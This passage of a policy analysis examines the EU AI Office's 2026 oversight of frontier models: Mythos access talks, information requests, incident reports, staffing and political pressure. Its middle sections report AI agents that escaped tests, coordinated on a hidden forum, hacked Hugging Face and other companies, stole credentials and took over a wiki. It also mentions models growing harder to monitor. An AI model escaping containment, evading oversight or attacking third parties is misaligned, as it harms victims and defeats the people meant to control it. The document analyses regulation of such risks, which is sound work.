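The other two lots share the remaining €2.3 million or so. One covers sociotechnical risks, meaning harms that arise from how people and institutions use AI. The consultancy Technopolis Group describes its part in that work in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

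FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, announced its contract in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Over three years, its consortium will work out with the Office how a model could contribute to a chemical or biological attack, develop tests, try to defeat models' safeguards and brief the Commission on new developments. Another member, SecureBio, will develop the biological tests and has already won a similar contract from the US government (SecureBio, 2026).

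The contractors in all the lots have broadly similar tasks, including developing tests that stay private to the European Commission. Companies can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so a private test is harder to game than a public benchmark.

The budget is small for this much work. If the consortium receives the full €1.8 million, it has €600,000 a year for six organisations. At an assumed €1,000 per person-day, that pays for 600 person-days a year. If two or three people spend 20 business days testing one model for one risk, they use 40 to 60 person-days, so the consortium could test 10 to 15 models a year if it did nothing else. It also has to develop the tests and run workshops, so about five a year is more realistic. That would be enough for one model from each of the main developers, but not for every release.

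The contractors' independence could also be disputed. SecureBio has already assessed one of Anthropic's risk reports, with access to non-public data. Before appointing it to evaluate a Claude model under Article 92, the Commission would have to find out whether that work involved a contract and how recent it was. Few organisations know how to test for biological risk, and many of them will have worked with the providers.

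The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre will build a secure platform for testing AI by the end of 2026. Power companies, public authorities and others will be able to use it to test how well a model finds and fixes security flaws, and will have to arrange their own access to the model and pay their own costs. The plan says the platform is not for evaluating models' compliance with the AI Act, which takes "different skills and resources". ENISA may learn things that help the Office judge a company's claims about cyber-attacks, but the Office would still need to commission its own evaluation.

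The same plan includes a separate EU "evaluation capacity", due in 2027. It must cover cybersecurity and may cover other risks, such as those from biotechnology. Providers could use it as an outside evaluator to meet the Code, and the Office would benefit from its reports. The Commission says it is creating this capacity because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

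### The five-month wait for Mythos

Before August 2026, the Office could only ask for access to a model. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, and other EU officials spent much of the spring trying to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

- **April 2026.** Anthropic unveiled the model and gave it to about 40 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Google, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute also received access, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*, a Lithuanian report. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states then demanded access too, because the model had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use, The Next Web reported.
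- **Early May.** Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. On 6 May, Sioli told a parliamentary committee that the Office had held talks with Anthropic but had not obtained access. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, describes both events.
- **19 May.** In a plenary debate, the Czech MEP Markéta Gregorová urged the EU to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.
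- **28–29 May.** Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) expected the meetings on 28 May, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* gives the date as 29 May.
- **31 May.** Anthropic offered access to ENISA, which would be the first EU body to join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).
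- **10 June.** ENISA still had no access because the two sides had not agreed on terms, a spokesperson told Pulcini, in *Cybersicurezza*. By then Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5, to selected partners.
- **June.** A US government directive barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. Washington lifted it on 30 June, but the model remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.
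- **10 September.** The Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it.

The offer came in June, which is when accounts such as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* date the agreement, but access took another three months. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1 and that ENISA did not get that version.

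Anthropic was only partly responsible for the delay. Pisonero Hernández reported in June, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the EU needed its own secure arrangements before it could receive the model. The two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. The American directive complicated matters further.

OpenAI offered access earlier and needed less persuasion. On 11 May, Politico reported that the company was in talks with the Commission about a new model that could find security flaws. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, had written to the Commission to offer access. A Commission spokesperson said that by September ENISA had received OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra (Sfrijan, 2026, *UE obține acces la Mythos 5, cel mai puternic model AI*).

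The offer made OpenAI look cooperative while its rival was under pressure, but OpenAI was not inviting anyone to check its safety claims. Osborne said the aim was to help institutions, utilities and infrastructure defend themselves. ENISA's access to Mythos is also limited to defensive use.

| Who | Model | Access | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | From April 2026 | Yes |
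| AI Office | Mythos Preview | None by 6 May | Analysis without access |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | Confirmed on 10 September | Under way in September |
| ENISA | Mythos 5.1 | Refused | None |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | By 10 September | Under way in September, according to BDM |
| AI Office | Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra | Not public | None known |

BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a French news report, reports that ENISA is testing both companies' models. No results appear to be public, and it is not known whether ENISA shares them with the AI Safety unit. The Next Web reported in July that the Office and its external evaluators had struggled to get access to several frontier models, including Mythos.

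### Could the Office now insist?

In May, a Commission spokesperson said that once the Office's powers began, the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. When access came in September, he credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not a formal order. The threat of an order may have helped, but nobody has said that it did.

It is also uncertain whether an order for Mythos 5 would have been lawful, and no court has ruled on the question. The Act covers models on the EU market, and in the summer Mythos 5 was available only to approved American organisations. The Office could reasonably argue that Anthropic sells the same model, with more restrictions, under the name Fable 5, and that to evaluate Fable 5 properly, testers would need to know what it could do if someone got around those restrictions.

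Models that customers can't use yet are even harder for the Office to test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Office would not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, unless the model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply even then. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* and other press reports therefore go further than the Commission's own position when they say it can demand to evaluate models before release.

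The American directive shows another limit. If the US government forbids a company to give foreigners access to a model, the Commission can threaten a fine or keep the model out of Europe, but neither would give the Commission's testers access.

Even so, a legal power is worth more than the goodwill the UK institute depends on. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute had no legal power to make either company submit one.

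### The promised blueprint

The July 2026 action plan also announced a "European Blueprint for structured access", which the Commission and ENISA were to draw up by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission did not appear to have published it.

The blueprint would set out who in Europe should get early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, under what security conditions and through what process. It would encourage companies to tell the EU about planned access programmes in advance, and include fallback measures in case a company or a foreign government cuts off access. It would create no new obligations, and The Record points out that the action plan as a whole lacks legal force.

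A blueprint might have shortened the Mythos negotiations by settling in advance how ENISA would keep the model secure. But it would do little to help the Office review Model Reports, because it concerns access for organisations that want to defend their networks. The Office already has a stronger power under Article 92, which covers all the systemic risks and doesn't require the provider's consent.

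### What the companies' outside evaluators can replace

The Code usually requires an external evaluation, and a good one can make it unnecessary for the Office to run its own test. The Office should be most willing to rely on an evaluation if the evaluators chose the tasks, had enough time, tested a version of the model without safeguards and reported everything they found. The Office's reviewers can check these conditions from the documents, which takes much less work than repeating the test.

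A company chooses its external evaluators and negotiates what they may examine, and they can't follow up the Office's suspicions unless the company agrees. An evaluator appointed under Article 92 answers to the Commission, which sets the terms of access and can stop the company from watching the evaluation.

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish, and that the talks were changing quickly (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, carried in The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that its past evaluators control their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text.

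These restrictions hurt the public more than the Office, since companies are allowed to redact very little of the Model Report they send the Office. But if approval rights let a company ask for changes before an evaluator finishes a report, the Office may receive a complete report that the company has already softened. Officials could guard against this by asking for earlier drafts or speaking to the evaluators directly.

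According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Such teams could watch tests as they happen and would not have to negotiate access for each new model. She considers access necessary but not sufficient, because providers also decide what counts as "safe", which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose these choices without dictating them. Her point also applies to testing under Article 92. Testers could find that a model completes 60 per cent of the steps in a simulated attack, but the company's own risk tiers would still determine whether that is too much, unless the Office was prepared to challenge them.

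## What has the Office done with the documents so far?

By early December 2026, the Office had sent formal questions to about 30 companies and further questions to two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had also reportedly judged some of those two companies' documents insufficient. The Commission does not appear to have announced any model evaluations, orders to providers or fines under the rules for general-purpose models. Four months is a short time for a regulator that has to defend its decisions in court, so the lack of fines is weak evidence about the Office's ability. Its questions are better evidence, and its judgments of the answers would be the best, but nearly all of those judgments are confidential.

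### A year of informal talks

From August 2025 to August 2026, the Office could question companies but couldn't make them answer, so it relied on informal technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler, who saw that year from the providers' side, calls the supervision "very cooperative".

The dialogues seem to have worked with companies that wanted to talk. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send its first formal questions on security to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv report. Officials had apparently learned enough from those developers not to question them formally for now, but the Commission may also be more lenient with friendly developers. It hasn't named the developers it left out, so outsiders can't check whether their answers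 justified leaving them out.

According to Mondaq, the firms that later received questions about copyright had not taken part in the dialogues. In March 2026, an official said the larger providers were hesitant to share information, and in May the Office still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Office could not yet fine companies, so a company with something to hide risked little by declining an invitation.

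The Office also meets companies in a signatories' taskforce, which discusses how to apply the Code. The taskforce can settle questions that many signatories share, but it is a poor place to examine one company's confidential report because competitors are present. Frequent taskforce meetings would therefore not prove that anyone had reviewed a Model Report.

Press accounts of Virkkunen's remarks in the autumn of 2026 mention incident reports and replies to formal requests, but no Model Report that the Office sent back or persuaded a company to change. This is weak evidence that there were none, because such changes might not become public. If an official pointed out a badly designed test and the company quietly reran it, the correction would appear in the changelog of a confidential document.

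### Two sets of break-ins before the powers began

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The Portuguese report *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* (Diário de Notícias) describes hundreds of agents that exchanged tens of thousands of messages on a hidden forum, reached the open internet and stole data and passwords. Soares reported that two OpenAI models powered the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

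The next day, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before going public. One official said the companies would supply more information and the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally" (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

The Office thus heard about both sets of break-ins from the companies themselves, before it could demand anything, so its informal contacts were of some use. But an early briefing is easier to give than a proper incident report. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved. The officials' remarks, as Foo reports them, don't show whether either company met that deadline.

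### The August requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. A Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's date of 29 August is therefore too late, and may be the day Virkkunen discussed the requests in public.

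The Office sent two sets of questions in August and a third in November:

| Date | Recipients | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| August | About 10 developers of the most advanced models | Protection against theft and escape, external evaluation, monitoring after release |
| August | About 20 companies | Compliance with EU copyright rules, summaries of training data |
| 6 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number and kind of incidents in Europe, the models involved, changes made afterwards |

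TVN24's Polish report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* quotes Virkkunen's figures for August. Mondaq and Nemko Digital both put the copyright set alone at more than 30 companies. But Virkkunen's two figures add up to about 30, close to the spokesman's total, so "more than 30" is probably the number for both sets together. If so, fewer companies had stayed out of the dialogues than Mondaq's account implies, and the number of general-purpose model providers in the EU is probably closer to 40 than 50.

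The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* and TVN24. TVN24 also reports that Chinese firms received questions. DeepSeek and Alibaba do not have to submit Model Reports, so if they were among the recipients, their replies may be the first risk documentation the Office has received from them.

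The copyright requests show little about the Office's ability to review risk assessments. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a summary of its training data, and a research group in Dublin had already listed the missing summaries.

The security questions took more knowledge to write. According to Nemko Digital, the Office asked how companies keep people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. The question about recommendations is useful because a company can commission an excellent evaluation and then ignore it. The Office also asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). That question took no special expertise to write, because the attack on Hugging Face had happened six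 weeks earlier.

The Office enclosed guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. According to TVN24, Virkkunen told reporters that the most advanced models had become so hard to assess that the work needed top experts and enough time. If the guidance is specific, for instance about how many days evaluators need, reviewers can later check a company's evaluations against it.

Virkkunen may have overstated the law. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she called the use of external experts to test very capable models an obligation under the AI Act. That requirement comes from the voluntary Code, not the Act. A company that hasn't signed the Code could reasonably reply that it tests its models in-house and explain why that is good enough. The Office would then have to judge the explanation, which takes more skill than noticing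 that an evaluator's report is missing.

Signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic should already have covered much of this in their Model Reports. The Office may have found too little detail in those reports, or may have wanted newer information. Asking again also has a legal advantage, because the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. An incomplete Model Report breaches only a voluntary code, so to impose a fine the Commission would have to show that the provider had also infringed the Act.

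Outsiders can't tell whether officials read the Model Reports before they wrote the questions. A question about a particular test result would be good evidence that someone had, but the published descriptions list only general topics, and about ten companies received questions on them. Mätzler seems to have been impressed, since one section of his article is headed "The AI Office has done its homework". His firm represents providers, so a demanding regulator is good for its business, but few other people outside the Commission and the companies are likely to have seen the questions.

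### Did the companies have to answer?

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, who says they were less simple than the title suggests. In EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The company has to answer only if the Commission adopts a formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction under the AI Act, but only for the AI systems that the Office supervises.

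The rules for models are stricter. Article 101 of the Act allows a fine for failing to answer a request under Article 91 and makes no exception for simple requests. Pisonero Hernández also quotes Virkkunen as saying before August that requests would become "mandatory". On a plain reading, a model provider that ignored the August questions risked a fine.

It would have had a defence, though, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, and a company could say that the title had led it to think a reply was optional. The warning that Article 91 requires in each request wouldn't rule out this defence, because it concerns false or incomplete answers, not a failure to reply. The Commission could avoid the problem by dropping the word "simple".

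Nobody has needed to test this. Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias and three other Portuguese outlets that all the companies that received the security questions had replied by 9 November.

### OpenAI's report about a German wiki

In September, the Commission spoke publicly about a single document that it was reviewing, a serious incident report from OpenAI. OpenAI had submitted it after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they intend to take. The Commission remained in contact with OpenAI.

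Regnier's remarks suggest that officials read incident reports for content. He did not say when the report arrived or under which provision OpenAI had filed it. The activity on the wiki began in the spring, and Hennis cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before telling the public. Without the report's arrival date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

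Hennis, who writes for a compliance consultancy, doubts that OpenAI had to report the episode. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, and a wiki filled with agents' messages doesn't obviously qualify. He thinks the Code still made reporting easier, because it states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If he's right, the Office is getting some information it could not have required.

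He also points to the Code's provisions on near misses, a category that doesn't exist in the Act. If serious incidents or near misses suggest that a company's risks are no longer acceptable, the company has to reassess its Framework and may have to update a Model Report. An official who receives an incident report should therefore check whether the argument about loss of control in that model's Model Report still holds. This check is demanding, and it goes much faster if the official has already read the Model Report. It is not public whether the Office asked OpenAI for a revised report after either the wiki episode or the attack on Hugging Face.

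### Documents that the Office found insufficient

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the July break-ins. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and then sent its formal requests, according to two summaries of the article, one by Constantin and the other in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

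This is the clearest public sign that officials have read a company's documents and judged them inadequate. The evidence is one news report, which Constantin's outlet did not verify independently. Neither summary describes what was missing, which matters because an official needs far less expertise to notice that a company has left out the number of affected systems than to see that its explanation of an escape is wrong. The documents seem to have been about the incidents, and neither summary mentions Model Reports.

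The word "investigating" may be too strong. ECO reports that on 9 November Virkkunen said the first step is always a request for information and that it is also possible to open investigations, which suggests the Commission had not yet opened one. She also said the questions about specific incidents dated from the previous Friday, 6 November, so the August requests, which Euronews linked to the break-ins, probably dealt with containment more generally.

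Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents to the Office, but that the reports did not give it a full picture. The Office still wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. It sent these basic questions 14 weeks after officials first raised the possibility of a formal follow-up. In the meantime, Anthropic had released two more models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

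On 9 October, four weeks before the Office sent the November questions, the European Commission convened the Scientific Panel for a special meeting about loss of control. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the experts warned that many incidents may go unreported, that leading developers' security practices are inadequate for increasingly powerful models, and that more capable models tend to stray further from their intended goals.

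More staff would have helped only up to a point. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Reviewers can't find an incident in a report if the company didn't know about it when writing the report. But a good reviewer can ask how the company would notice an escape. Virkkunen described the August questions about monitoring as covering models already on the market, but the July break-ins happened during tests.

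The November questions went to only two companies, although Virkkunen said others had had incidents too, and Borak mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models. A small unit can reasonably start with the worst cases. But Meta sends no Model Reports, so the Office probably knows less about how Meta tests its models than about how OpenAI and Anthropic test theirs.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

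The Office's power to pursue the July break-ins is in dispute because the models escaped during testing, before the companies had put them on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. In his view, lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and it is "a bit of a stretch" to claim a company has put an agent into service when the agent has broken out.

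An anonymous Commission official considers the Act enforceable only once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for making somebody responsible for an escape, but it doesn't establish that a law about placing products on the market already does so. The Act's text gives the Commission better support, because some duties, such as notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, can begin before release. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to attack Hugging Face.

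Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural, at least for a model the company has never sold. If the model was on sale in Europe when it escaped from a test, the company's position would be much weaker, because the duties to assess and reduce its risks would already apply.

The Commission may not need to win this argument to review the documents. When a signatory releases a model that once escaped from a test, the signatory has to explain in the Model Report why the risks of loss of control and cyber-attack are acceptable. The escape is relevant to that explanation, and the Office can ask about it under Article 91. However, the Office would get an answer only after the model was on the market, and none if the company never released it.

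Neither summary of the Euronews article includes a response from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is unclear whether they accept the Commission's view, though both have kept reporting to the Office. If either company refused to answer a question, arguing that the Act did not apply, the Office would need skilled litigators more than model testers.

### Replies still under analysis

On 9 November, 11 weeks after sending the August requests, the Office was still analysing the replies. A quick reading of a Model Report might take 15 person-days. If each security reply took as long, ten replies would take 150 person-days, or about a month's work for nine reviewers. But the deadline for replies is not public, and the Office may have received them only in October. It would also have little reason to announce its conclusions before deciding whether to act on them. It is too early to call this a backlog,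 but it will look like one if the companies have heard nothing by the spring of 2027.

The Commission announced its next formal requests on 2 December, when the EU's ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images took effect. It questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about "nudification" apps (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). It sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, which a different team enforces. The AI Office shares responsibility for the ban with national authorities, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for it until 8 January 2027.

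## Do independence, secrecy or politics limit scrutiny more than staffing?

The size of the AI Safety unit determines how many Model Reports officials can read closely. Once they find a weak report, politics probably matters more than staffing, because the Commission's leaders, not the unit, decide on fines. Even if the Office had 200 reviewers, outsiders still couldn't see the reports, and companies would still know far more about their models than any official. Supporters of active enforcement reply that a small regulator can still do a lot if it watches few companies and can punish false answers.

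### Promoting AI and policing it

The same director oversees the Office's promotion of AI and its supervision of AI developers. According to Uuk, when the Office briefed the Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026, it covered its enforcement and innovation work in one session. An official whose colleagues work to persuade hospitals and factories to use AI may hesitate to recommend taking a popular model off the market.

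The EU could have given this work to a separate agency instead of a Commission department. Novelli and colleagues explain that a department gives the Commission the most control and an agency gives it less, but they also cite research showing that most EU agencies keep strong ties to the department they regard as their parent. A separate agency might therefore have been less independent than it sounds, and it would have had to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

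The Commission's goal of promoting AI in Europe also gives it little reason to protect OpenAI or Google. It wants "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, and *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the Commission's relationship with the big American companies as already tense. Still, many European businesses build on American models and would complain if one became unavailable. The Commission is probably most tempted to be lenient with Mistral AI, the only European company among the main developers that have signed the safety chapter.

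There is some evidence that political priorities slow enforcement, but no public evidence that anyone has softened a review to help the AI industry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article, based on more than 20 interviews, which reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to regulate more heavily, given the possible costs if other countries did not follow. Voss, a member of von der Leyen's German party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field.

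Virkkunen disagrees. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that she repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. She and Voss could both be right, because the Act could be adequate but enforced too slowly.

The double mandate is therefore a modest concern for document review and a larger one for enforcement. A biologist in the AI Safety unit can write a highly critical assessment of a Model Report without asking a commissioner for permission, but cannot impose a fine.

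### The cost of fining an American company

In July 2026, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on competition between large digital companies. President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warning that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. He also threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine for Alphabet under the AI Act is about ten times as large as the July fine. Tariffs would also hurt European exporters outside the AI industry, so commissioners responsible for trade and industry have reason to object to a fine under the AI Act.

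Such objections can cause delay. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the EU's trade commissioner had held up a different fine on Google, over its advertising business. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

The Commission has continued to act against American companies in other ways, opening an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexually explicit images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. A month after the July threats, the AI Office sent its first formal questions to AI developers. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that, according to MLex, Meta was among the recipients. Trade pressure has evidently not stopped the Office from asking for documents.

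But the Commission risks much less by asking a question than by imposing a fine. In *Finish the job. Enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), an open letter to von der Leyen dated 22 July, European entrepreneurs and investors complained that the promise to enforce that law was "still largely unkept". Many of them presumably compete with the companies they want punished, so they are not neutral. Even so, one large fine, against Google that same month, had plainly not convinced them that the Commission was keeping its promise.

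The pressure may have eased a little since November, when the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped a weakened Trump would make a global agreement on AI more likely. But Trump is still president and can threaten tariffs.

Outsiders can't measure how much the threats deter the Commission, because they can't tell whether it dropped a fine out of fear or for lack of evidence. Its record suggests delay, and perhaps smaller fines, more than complete inaction. Delay could still weaken the review of documents, because a company that doesn't expect a fine has less reason to answer the Office's early questions fully, however good the questions are.

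### Reports that outsiders cannot read

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and others involved in applying the Act, to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain, including source code and the documents companies supply about systemic risks. The rule makes sense because some of the material could help an attacker, and companies would probably write less candidly if competitors could read it.

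The public gets a summary at most. Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish one only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it need only describe the test results and safeguards at a high level.

Some companies publish much more than the minimum. The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 could question the RNA design test because Anthropic's system card gave details of the time and computing resources the model had. A short summary could have reported only that the model stayed below the threshold. Public scrutiny of a safety case therefore depends largely on how much the company chooses to publish.

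The Act requires every provider to publish a training-data summary. The AI Accountability Lab could therefore name the models that lacked one, and anyone can now check whether the Office has made their providers comply. Nobody can check Model Reports this way, because providers don't have to publish them.

The Office's own work is nearly as hard to see. It could publish the number of Model Reports it has received, how long it took to respond to them, and how many led to further questions, without revealing trade secrets.

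The Advisory Forum, which is meant to bring in outside views, was also late. Applications closed in September 2025, and civil society groups and researchers later complained to Sioli, in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, about the Forum's slow and opaque creation. The Forum elected its two co-chairs, one from a digital rights group and one from an AI company, only in November 2026. Its members can ask the Office how it reviews reports but have no right to read them.

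A good official can still read a report well, but a careless reading would embarrass nobody, and independent experts can't point out what the official missed. Secrecy is also the main reason the argument about staffing is so hard to settle. If the public could see the Office's replies to companies, the number of people who wrote them would matter much less.

### What only the company knows

A company knows which tests it ran and then dropped, what its engineers disagreed about, and how the model behaves when staff use it for their own work. The company chooses which parts of this to include in its Model Report. When the Code came out, The Future Society complained that "providers got what they wanted", as Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* reported. The group objected, among other things, to the discretion the Code leaves providers.

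The exemption from external evaluation for "similarly safe or safer" models shows how that discretion works. The company makes the comparison first, using its own tests. If it underestimates the model's risks, it may also avoid the external evaluation that would have exposed the mistake.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to supervise. A Model Report accompanies a release, so the Office may never receive one for a model the company doesn't release. Scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use in Europe, according to Jahangir.

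Politicians sometimes exaggerate how little the AI Office knows. Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, said of the attack on Hugging Face that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. The Commission says OpenAI had told its officials first, so Benifei seems to have been describing what Parliament knew, not what the Office knew. On either account, Brussels depended on the company to tell it about the attack.

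Sometimes the company doesn't know either. In November, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of an article by Maximilian Henning.

The law eases the problem by putting the burden of explanation on the company. A signatory must justify its decision to release a model, so an official can reject a weak argument without proving that the model is dangerous. This advantage is smaller when the Commission wants to impose a fine, because it must then show that the company broke the law.

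Companies also risk a fine for lying. How strongly this deters a company depends on its chance of being caught:

expected fine = chance of being caught × size of the fine

Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, so that the maximum fine is €600 million, and an honest answer would delay a launch at a cost of €50 million. The company would expect to save money by lying if it put its chance of being caught below about 8 per cent (50 ÷ 600). The expected fine is €30 million at a 5 per cent chance and €300 million at 50 per cent.

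Real companies also care about their reputation, and the Commission might impose much less than the maximum. But the calculation shows why the Office only has to make discovery likely enough to worry a company, rather than verify every claim. Occasional evaluations, well-placed whistleblowers and independent testers can each make discovery more likely, though the Office still needs staff to run the evaluations and follow up on tips.

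Several MEPs, including Benifei, Voss and van Sparrentak, also want new liability rules after the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive. The threat of lawsuits could make companies more careful without any work by the Office. But a court would usually examine a safety document only after the harm has happened.

Of the four problems, the information gap limits document review most directly. The Office can narrow the gap with tests and difficult questions, but even a fully independent and fully staffed regulator would know less than the company.

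### A small team with few companies to watch

In July 2026, researchers, academics and civil society representatives sent von der Leyen and Virkkunen an open letter about systemic-risk models. They urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve" as soon as concerns arose. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director signed the letter, lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell, several MEPs and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Bengio also sits on the Scientific Panel, which advises the Office.

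The signatories argued that the credibility of the whole regime depends on "penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate its existing staff on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, rather than wait for more people. But she warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because they had produced no visible "warning shot". SaferAI belongs to a consortium that develops tests for the Office, so it may gain from more testing, but her argument about priorities doesn't depend on that interest.

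A rough calculation supports her. If the AI Safety unit's 36 people were divided among the five main developers, each company would have about seven people watching it. Even if half were busy with other work, three or four would be left. They could learn one developer's methods well and notice when it repeated an argument with less evidence. The plan's weakness is that a dangerous model might come from a company outside the five.

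The Office seems to have set similar priorities. Before enforcement began, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office was expected to tackle issues such as safety and security first. The Office then questioned about ten leading developers on security and followed up with two of them in November. That month, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to ensure that the questions were followed by evaluations and, if necessary, by fines or the removal of models from the market.

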